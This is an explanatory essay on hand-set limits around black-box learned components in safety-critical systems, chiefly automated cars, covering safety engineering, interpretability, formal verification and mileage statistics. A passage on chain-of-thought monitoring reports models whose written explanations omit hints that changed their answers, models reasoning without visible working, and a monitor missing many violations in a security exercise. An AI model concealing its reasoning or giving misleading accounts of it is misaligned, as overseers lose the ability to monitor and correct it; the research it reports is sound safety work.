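# Black-box machine learning and hand-specified limits in safety-critical systems

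## Learned components and what safety engineering asks of them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can hurt people, damage the environment or cause some other catastrophe. Standard examples are flight controls, nuclear reactors, ventilators and car brakes. For decades engineers have built such systems from parts they could specify in writing and check against the specification. Many newer systems also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer's instructions. A large learned component is to some degree a black box, because engineers can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot read the reasons for its behaviour from its inner workings. So they often constrain it from outside, with written requirements, numeric limits, declared operating conditions and simpler devices that can override it. Most of the public evidence on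 how well this works comes from automated cars.

No safety-critical system is free of risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe once its risk falls below what society tolerates in that setting. The standard for commercial aviation is very high. At the 2022 accident rate for jets, a person could take one flight every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

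### Autonomous and semi-autonomous

In everyday usage, an autonomous machine does its whole task unsupervised, while a semi-autonomous one does much of the work under a person's supervision. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis with no driver on board. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the service at 14 cities in September 2026. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) can look similar to a passenger, since it steers, brakes and changes lanes along a chosen route. But the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which approved it for use in the Netherlands in 2026, states that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible.

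*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a 2021 standard from ISO and the engineering association SAE International (available from iTeh Standards), defines the formal vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to how the work is divided between the person and the system. It also lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term, though the word is still widely used. Tesla's system is at Level 2, where the car handles steering and speed and the driver supervises. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over on request. A robotaxi, at Level 4, does all the driving and must also carry out its own fallback, the pre-planned action for when normal operation cannot continue. In the standard's example, a car that suffers a failure switches on its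 hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

A Level 4 system has to manage all this only within its operational design domain (ODD), the written list of conditions in which it is meant to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives restrictions on geography, time of day and road characteristics as typical entries. The list also limits what the developer has to prove. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle is safe in those conditions, and narrow the conditions if they cannot.

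### How training differs from programming

A programmer might write a rule that a car should brake if the gap to an obstacle is under 20 m. Anyone can read this rule and see what is wrong with it. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 12 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 48 m from 100 km/h, so the rule is adequate in town but brakes far too late on a motorway. An engineer who notices this can make the threshold depend on speed, and will know exactly what has changed.

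The 20 in that rule is a hand-set parameter, a number or rule that engineers choose to limit or shape behaviour. Real systems have many of them. Tesla's European cars, for example, let the driver set how far the car may exceed the speed limit it detects. According to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026), a change that RDW approved in November 2026 cut the maximum margin from 50% to 10%. On a 100 km/h road, that lowers the maximum speed from 150 km/h to 110 km/h.

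With a learned component, nobody writes the threshold. Engineers collect examples, each pairing an input with the output they want: a camera image with the label "pedestrian", or a stretch of road with the braking that a human driver applied there. They choose a model, which is a very large formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. And they choose a training objective, usually a loss function that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. In its simplest form the loss is an average over the n examples:

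L(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the desired output, f(xᵢ; w) the model's actual output with weights w, and ℓ the penalty for the difference between the two outputs. A training program calculates the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. The resulting weights are the component. Engineers choose the data, the formula and the penalty, but the training program sets the weights, and no single weight corresponds to the 20 in the braking rule.

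Training rarely reduces the loss to zero, as the National Academies point out, and even a model with zero loss on its training data is not guaranteed to be correct on new images. Statistical bounds on the error exist, but they depend on assumptions that real deployments violate.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes two phases of training for driving models. In the first, imitation learning, the model learns to predict how human drivers used the wheel and pedals. The model then drives smoothly and naturally in common situations but poorly in rare ones, because the recordings contain few examples of them. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the model tries out actions, often in simulation, and a reward signal scores the results for things like safety margin and smoothness. People still have to design the reward, so some hand specification remains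 here too, though it now applies to how behaviour is scored rather than to the behaviour itself. Nebot and Berrio Perez favour learned driving, but they count reward design among the open difficulties.

### From camera to steering wheel

Traditional automated cars divide driving into four stages. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, which should now include the pedestrian. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning selects a path and speed for the car, in this case slowing it and leaving room for the pedestrian. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. If the car fails to slow, engineers can check what each stage passed to the next to find out whether the pedestrian was missing from the list or the planner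 failed to account for them.

Perception is nearly always learned, because nobody has managed to specify by hand what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. The typical design in the National Academies report uses eight computer vision components for perception. Planning and control have been more mixed, and the report describes both as open to learned or traditional methods. Current practice has moved further towards learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large learned model that handles perception, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, which a separate onboard layer verifies.

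An end-to-end model merges the stages into one learned model that turns sensor data into driving actions or a planned path. Engineers train all of it jointly, so an error in the final driving adjusts weights throughout the model, back to the layers that process camera input. Joint training is appealing because a perception module built separately may score well on detection metrics that have little to do with good planning, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. Tesla adopted this approach in 2024, when, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Wayve and Waabi are pursuing the same approach.

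The label "end-to-end" causes much confusion. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who says the term describes a way of training and does not rule out separate modules. Waymo also trains its model end to end, but keeps a few large modules that output readable lists of objects and road features. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a pure end-to-end design risks "black box failures". Waymo is not a neutral judge of its rivals' designs, and Axios noted that the standards it recommends also favour its own head start. Tesla defends the pure design on the grounds that its engineers found human driving judgment very hard to put into code, though it concedes that hand-written structure was easier to debug. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov similarly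 describes the difficulty of listing by hand all the variables a good driver needs. The two companies largely agree that driving should be learned, but disagree about how much readable structure to keep.

### The classical safety process

Safety engineers had an established process long before learned components came into use. General standards such as IEC 61508 define it for programmable electronics, ISO 26262 for cars, and DO-178C for aviation software. The National Academies describe the usual order of steps, which a simple emergency braking function can illustrate.

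Engineers start with hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the system could do harm, such as driving into a stopped vehicle or braking hard for no reason and causing a crash from behind. They estimate how likely and how severe each one is and decide on a safeguard. Next they write requirements. A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system or component must do, and under which conditions: "when a stationary obstacle lies in the car's path and the gap is less than the stopping distance plus 5 m, the car shall apply full braking within 0.2 seconds." The whole set of requirements is the specification. The engineers design the system and write its code only after the specification is complete.

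The next steps are verification, which establishes that the engineers built the system as specified, and validation, which establishes that the specification was right, so that a car meeting every requirement is safe to use. Maintenance and monitoring follow, along with the documents for the certifying body. Engineers often draw the sequence as a V, with requirements and design going down the left arm, the code at the bottom and the tests going up the right. The drawing is meant to help them catch mistakes early, since an error in the requirements costs far more to fix once a finished product has been built on it.

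Engineers trace each requirement by recording the hazard it addresses, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The braking requirement above would trace to one short function and to a set of tests, run at several speeds, with obstacles just inside and just outside the threshold. These links reveal requirements that have no test, as well as code that serves no requirement and may do harm. They also show which code and tests to revisit when someone changes the 5 m to 8 m, and which hazard is unresolved again when a test fails.

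### Where a learned component breaks the chain

When a neural network replaces the function that finds obstacles, the hazard analysis still holds, because missing a pedestrian is as bad as before and just as easy to write down. "The car shall detect pedestrians" still works as a requirement for the car, but nobody knows how to turn it into a checkable statement about pixels. In practice, the National Academies conclude, the specification for each learned component "is a set of training examples". This specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect every possible image. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples will get a response between their two answers. Some learning methods do not reliably behave that way.

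The next link, from requirement to code, cannot be made because the network's behavior depends on its learned weights. An engineer could review every line of the training program and the code that runs the network, find no mistake, and still not know whether the car will brake for someone in a dark coat at dusk. Changes are also harder to contain. Retraining on new examples to fix one failure can shift weights that matter elsewhere, so the old test results no longer show how the new version behaves.

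Verification then has to rely on testing. According to the National Academies, mathematical proofs about neural networks cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large models. Testing can also miss faults. The committee gives the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. The system would pass a test in which the bears were also photographed in snow.

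The committee also points out that an error rate of 5% is excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, while safety standards envisage failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is for mistakes per photograph and the second is usually for dangerous failures per hour, and a car has many chances to detect the same pedestrian. Still, the gap is so wide that the committee considers it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone, and it wants designers to assume that perception will sometimes be wrong.

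Before approving Tesla's system, RDW made more than 1,000 test runs, spent over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million km of European driving, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports Tesla's own North American figure of one major collision per 9.67 million km driven with the system engaged, more than five times the distance in the European data. Because 1.8 million km is too little driving to measure how often serious crashes happen, the approval also had to rest on other evidence. All of the evidence concerns a car with a driver watching.

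Some situations will also be missing from the tests altogether. A design envelope is all the situations that the design takes into account, whether or not the ODD lists them. If an ODD reads "city streets, daylight, dry weather", a kind of vehicle that no one on the team had thought of could turn up inside the ODD but outside the design envelope. A separate car standard, ISO 21448, deals with dangers of this sort, where nothing has malfunctioned but the system has met something beyond its abilities. The National Academies recommend novelty detectors that raise an alarm on unfamiliar inputs, but these are learned components too. Their error estimates depend on the novelties used in testing resembling the ones still to come, which nobody can check before deployment.

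The committee concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. It would keep the classical process but change what goes into it. Engineers would divide the operating conditions into scenarios and specify how much training data the component needs for each one and how varied that data must be. A separate team would gather its own data for the checks. Some existing standards go further and forbid certain uses of machine learning. Companies with vehicles already on the road have had to devise their own safeguards, which do not always restore the traceability of the classical process. Waymo, for example, checks the paths its model proposes with a layer that enforces physical limits and traffic laws. People can write down and trace those rules, but Waymo describes the layer itself as "AI-based".

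## What "black box" means and how far models can be read

People call a model a black box for at least four reasons. Its maker may keep it secret, its weights may make no sense to anyone, its behaviour on new inputs may be unpredictable, or nobody may have written down what it is supposed to do. These problems need different remedies, and a camera-based pedestrian detector can have all four.

### Four kinds of opacity

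Secrecy is the simplest problem. If a carmaker keeps its detector private, a crash investigator cannot examine it, but the carmaker's own engineers can. A disclosure law would fix this, and would work just as well for hand-written code.

Suppose the carmaker then publishes the detector. Outsiders now have a file of perhaps 50 million weights and the formula that combines them. They could work out by hand that the detector gives a certain image a pedestrian score of 0.31, too low to trigger braking, and still not know what kept the score down. In 2023 Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* described the same problem in language models, where researchers know the arithmetic exactly but do not know why it produces the behaviour they see, which makes it hard to certify that a model is safe.

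Engineers have tools for explaining single outputs. A heat map, for instance, marks the pixels that most affected the score. It might show that the detector found a woman crossing the road mainly by her legs, but not whether it would find her in a long coat, or with a parked car hiding her from the waist down. Testing answers such questions only for the cases that someone tries. Language models have the same problem, and a central research question in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* is how well test results carry over to unfamiliar situations.

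A detector could be public, readable and fully predictable, and its engineers could know that it ignores both mannequins in shop windows and a person crouching at the kerb to tie a shoelace. They could call ignoring the person a fault only if they had some statement of what the detector should find, and the training images may not provide one.

Engineers set limits on a model from outside mainly because they cannot read its weights or predict its behaviour. Some researchers would rather remove the opacity by using simpler models, interpreting trained models, or proving properties of them.

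### Models simple enough to read

In the 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticized the practice of training a black box and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model matched the black box on every input, it would be the same function, and the black box would be unnecessary. If it matches on 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user cannot tell whether a given case is one of them.

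Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and which may draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin compared it with a short list of rules found by a learning algorithm. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant's lawyer can read it, check it and object to its use of age and sex.

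Rudin concluded that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and readability. This claim is strongest where each input is meaningful by itself, as a count of prior offences is, rather than where the inputs are the brightness values of individual pixels.

Rudin's group built networks that label an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. The explanation for a bird's label might be that its wing resembles a wing in a known example. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues replied in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that what the network measures as similar can be very different from what a person sees as similar. Even compressing an image file could change which parts matched. If a pedestrian detector were built this way, its explanation might show a similar coat from the training images when the match was actually based on compression noise.

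The philosopher Alex John London made a different objection, also in 2019, arguing that well-tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it did. This is a good argument for medicines, where the outcomes that matter can be counted in a trial, but it is weaker for pedestrian detection, where serious failures are too rare to count in road tests.

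Simple models therefore suit the parts of a car whose inputs are already quantities such as gaps and speeds, but engineers still need the large network for perception.

### Reading trained networks

A neuron in such a network is a unit that combines numbers from earlier in the network and outputs one number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what neurons, and groups of them, compute.

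Sometimes this exposes a fault directly. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* mapped what an image network responds to and found that it told woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture made the network misclassify it 45% of the time. This is the same type of fault as recognising bears by the snow behind them.

Reading whole networks proved much harder. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would represent one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image model, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to split a model's activity into cleaner "features". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts the disappointment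 that followed. Different teams got different sets of features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" could fire on text with no logical connection to religion. In practical uses such as lie detection, sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that much of this detour had been unnecessary. Cammarata audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one accepts as "one thing".

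The image results are closer to pedestrian detection. In early work, almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were readable. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in model size or training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

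In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not directly comparable with the later 90%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. In GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%, Cammarata now judges that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. That is still a large change, but its size depends on the definition of interpretable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition too loose.

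Other groups have found supporting evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

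One neuron in the study adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is easy to read, but an automated description of when it fires did not mention John.

### From readable neurons to a safety argument

Suppose engineers had a sensible label for nearly every neuron in a pedestrian detector. For those labels to support a claim such as "the detector finds every person within 40 m in daylight", they would have to hold on images unlike the ones used to write them, and the engineers would have to know what the neurons do in combination.

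The best measurements so far concern language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so the model seems to rely mostly on its strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

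These results are impressive as network science, but they fall short of what a safety engineer needs. An accuracy of 95% means one mistake in twenty on a fairly easy comparison, far from what safety standards require of critical subsystems. The 2.9% is an average, so the effect could be much larger on a few unusual inputs, which are the ones that matter for safety. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really mix several meanings. If even 2% of the 307,200 neurons in a network the size of GPT-2 XL stayed unexplained, that would be more than 6,000 neurons.

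Larger models may be harder to read because explaining a single step can involve far more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep its loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token (a word or piece of a word).

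Nanda objects that correctly identifying individual neurons doesn't show what they do in combination. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. In a detector, a "person" neuron and a "billboard" neuron might together suppress the alarm. That would be right for a person pictured in an advertisement, but wrong if it also happened when someone stood in front of one. Researchers could not tell from a list of labels whether the network makes this mistake.

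Reading a model does help auditors find particular faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that examining neurons helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately built into models. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Once auditors have found a fault, engineers can add it to the hazard analysis and write tests for it. If auditors find nothing, engineers learn much less, because nobody yet knows what share of faults this kind of search would catch.

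### Reasoning written out in words

Many language models write out steps in ordinary words before they answer or act. People can read this text, called a chain of thought, and so can a second model acting as a monitor. This is useful mainly for software agents. A pedestrian detector, for example, outputs boxes and scores, not written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in such monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could make it unworkable.

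A model's written explanation may leave out what drove its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic researchers slipped two models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Newer models also depend less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working.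 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). No earlier model in the test had got beyond about 6 minutes.

This looks like a side effect of general progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and its researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. Models are also gaining control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still treated their lack of control as a safeguard. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving out content when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands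 of words.

More text does not always help a monitor. In a simulated security exercise that Exame describes, the monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or an explanation, so the result may be specific to this test. In other experiments, the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

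The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. Bakker and Anwar have not shown that these gains would keep up with the decline in frontier models. For now, an alarming chain of thought is a good reason to stop an agent, but a harmless one is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

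### Proving properties of networks

Formal verification takes another route and does not require anyone to understand the neurons. Engineers write down a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and a program tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network. The program either finds a proof, finds an input that breaks the property, or runs out of time. A proof covers every input in X, including the ones that no tester would have thought of, which no amount of sampling can do.

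The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. This was too large for the intended hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and chooses between "clear of conflict" and four turns.

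Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a solver for such networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each ACAS Xu network has 300 internal neurons that output zero for negative inputs (off) and pass positive ones on unchanged (on), giving up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Within any one combination, the network is a linear function, which a solver can handle easily. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when the proof requires it, because most combinations never matter.

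One of the properties checked was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and flying towards this one. The solver proved that this property held for all 42 networks on which it was checked. It also found an input on which the network violated another property, which limits the advice that may follow an earlier weak left turn.

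Tools have since improved greatly. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, attracted eight teams in 2025, and its problem sets have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But the cost depends on the property as well as on the network, and for the large image networks the properties are usually modest. A typical one for a pedestrian detector would take a single photograph x₀ and require that

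for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, the pedestrian score s(x) is at least 0.5

When ε is one brightness level out of 255, this rules out a failure caused by faint noise on that photograph. It does not cover the same pedestrian one pace further to the left, because moving a dark coat across a light wall changes many pixels by far more than one brightness level.

The property also requires a person to have decided that x₀ shows a pedestrian. Many robustness checks don't require even that, and test only whether the network's answer stays the same under small changes. A detector could be proved robust in this sense even if it misses a child in x₀ and in every slightly noisier version of the picture.

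The ACAS Xu researchers had an easier job in this respect because people can state requirements in terms of distance, angle and speed, and the original table already recorded the intended advice. Even so, the proofs applied only to the properties they wrote down, and a network could satisfy all of those properties and still give bad advice in a situation they don't cover. A pedestrian detector has no such table, and engineers who want to prove that it finds every pedestrian would first have to define the set of all images that contain one.

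## The argument from opacity to hand-set limits

The case for putting hand-set limits around a learned component runs roughly as follows:

1. A safety-critical system needs evidence of acceptable behaviour before people use it.
2. For ordinary software, much of that evidence comes from tracing requirements to code.
3. A learned component offers no such trace.
4. Testing alone cannot fill the gap.
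5. Engineers can bound a component's behaviour from outside without reading the model.

Therefore engineers should specify limits.

### Evidence before use

The drawback of asking for evidence first is that people go on dying in ordinary crashes while developers collect it. *The Enemy of Good*, a report by the US research institute RAND, compared early and late deployment of automated cars and found that earlier deployment would probably save more lives. Large improvements may take a long time and may be hard to achieve before the cars are in use.

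This is mostly an objection to requiring too much safety before release. As Waymo describes RAND's model, the cars released early would crash only slightly less often than people do, and someone would still need evidence that a particular car is that safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that releasing cars even before they match the average driver would help them catch up sooner, and so save more lives overall. It also warns that public anger after a crash could stop the industry altogether.

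A sensible compromise is to ask for evidence in proportion to exposure. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night covers about 22 million miles a year. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would cause about 0.24 deaths a year, or 2.4 if the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers. A regulator might allow such a pilot on fairly good evidence that the cars are not much worse than people, and demand far stronger evidence before allowing 100,000 of them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), recommend pilot studies for this reason, along with rules that regulators revise as results come in.

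### What tracing shows about ordinary software

A complete set of traces does not show how often a program will fail. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can sometimes measure the failure rate, and that if they merely follow a standard in those cases, they may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, however, concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only fairly modest reliability claims have scientific support.

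Littlewood's conclusion makes tracing more important. If nobody can measure a very low failure rate directly, confidence in it has to come from elsewhere. Checking the design is the obvious candidate, because software fails from mistakes that were there from the start, not from wear. Tracing will not find all of them, and a team can trace a bad requirement perfectly, but the premise claims only that tracing supplies much of the evidence.

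### Tracing to data instead of code

Interpreting the network would be one way to restore the trace, but interpretability methods cannot yet support the claims a safety engineer needs. A more practical idea is to trace requirements to data, using the scenarios that the National Academies propose. One scenario might be a right turn across a pedestrian crossing on a wet night, with its own accuracy target. Engineers can plot accuracy against the amount of data to estimate how many examples they need, and they can penalize errors more heavily in training where a mistake could kill someone. If the system fails a test, they know which data to check first.

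This is a kind of trace, so the third premise is too strong as stated. But the link is much weaker than a link to code, because images of a crossing at night only influence the weights, along with millions of other images. A good test result shows that the network made few errors on the pictures the team thought to collect. If the team varied the pedestrians' height, clothing and speed but included nobody in a wheelchair, the error rate could be very low even if the network missed every wheelchair user.

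### How many miles would be enough

Perhaps none of this matters if developers can simply drive the finished car for long enough. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, and let p be its true probability of a fatal crash in any one mile. If p is the same for every mile and the miles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For human drivers, take p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, from the US death rate in 2013. A fleet exactly that dangerous would still have a 37% chance of a clean record after 92 million miles, the average distance between deaths. To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than people, the developer has to drive until the chance of such luck falls to 5%:

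e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05

n ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock published this figure. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

Stronger claims require much more driving. If a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, its developer needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Driving that far would take the same 100 cars roughly five centuries. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the basic claim about injuries needs only 3.9 million injury-free miles.

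The figure of 275 million miles is inexact. Driverless Future objects that it mixes up deaths and crashes. One crash can kill several people, so human drivers have fewer fatal crashes than deaths per mile, which raises the requirement to about 290 million miles. Another mismatch lowers the requirement. Many crashes involve more than one vehicle (the US average is 1.8 for police-reported crashes of all kinds, according to Waymo), so a human-driven car is in a crash more often than the number of crashes per mile suggests.

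The assumption that all miles are alike matters more. A developer could collect millions of miles on empty roads at noon and learn little about how the system handles a crowded junction in the rain. None of the cities in Waymo's safety comparison gets much snow, for example. Successive miles may also not be independent, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for this in its calculations.

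### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation has much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

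Repairing faults along the way does not solve the problem. Developers usually test a program until it fails, fix it and resume testing. A statistical model can then extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over the first six faults. The model predicted that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

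Engineers cannot simply add backups and multiply the failure rates either. Suppose three programs vote on each answer and each is wrong once in a million inputs. If they fail independently, two or more will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. Independence is a fair assumption for computers with separate power supplies, but different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that such joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe.

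The same difficulty affects a proposal to reduce testing for automated cars. Working at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed formal driving limits in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their target is fewer than one death per billion hours of driving, which they estimate would take 30 billion miles of testing to verify. They propose to check the sensing with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. If heavy rain degrades both subsystems at once, they would need more recorded driving.

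Matching human drivers is an easier target than either of these. At an average speed of 25 mph, human driving causes about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli regard testing as hopeless for rates below 1 per 10 million hours, so the human rate is just high enough to test, provided that the fleet is very large.

Developers can simulate billions of miles cheaply, but they then have to show that the simulated road users behave like real ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye imagine new driving software that very occasionally makes an odd move and confuses the people around it. A simulator that perfectly predicted the old software's crash rate could still miss this confusion, because the old software never made that move. The example is sound, although Mobileye was promoting its own alternative.

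### What a very large fleet changes

In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* put Waymo's total at 170 million driverless miles. That number was already out of date, since Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million by the end of March. Waymo's safety data page gives 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

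This does not settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The 275 million mile figure applies only to a record with no fatal crash, so it depends on which crashes are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports a crash in Dallas in which a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's crash comparisons include any crash with contact, regardless of fault, and under that rule this death would count. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical comparison of deaths.

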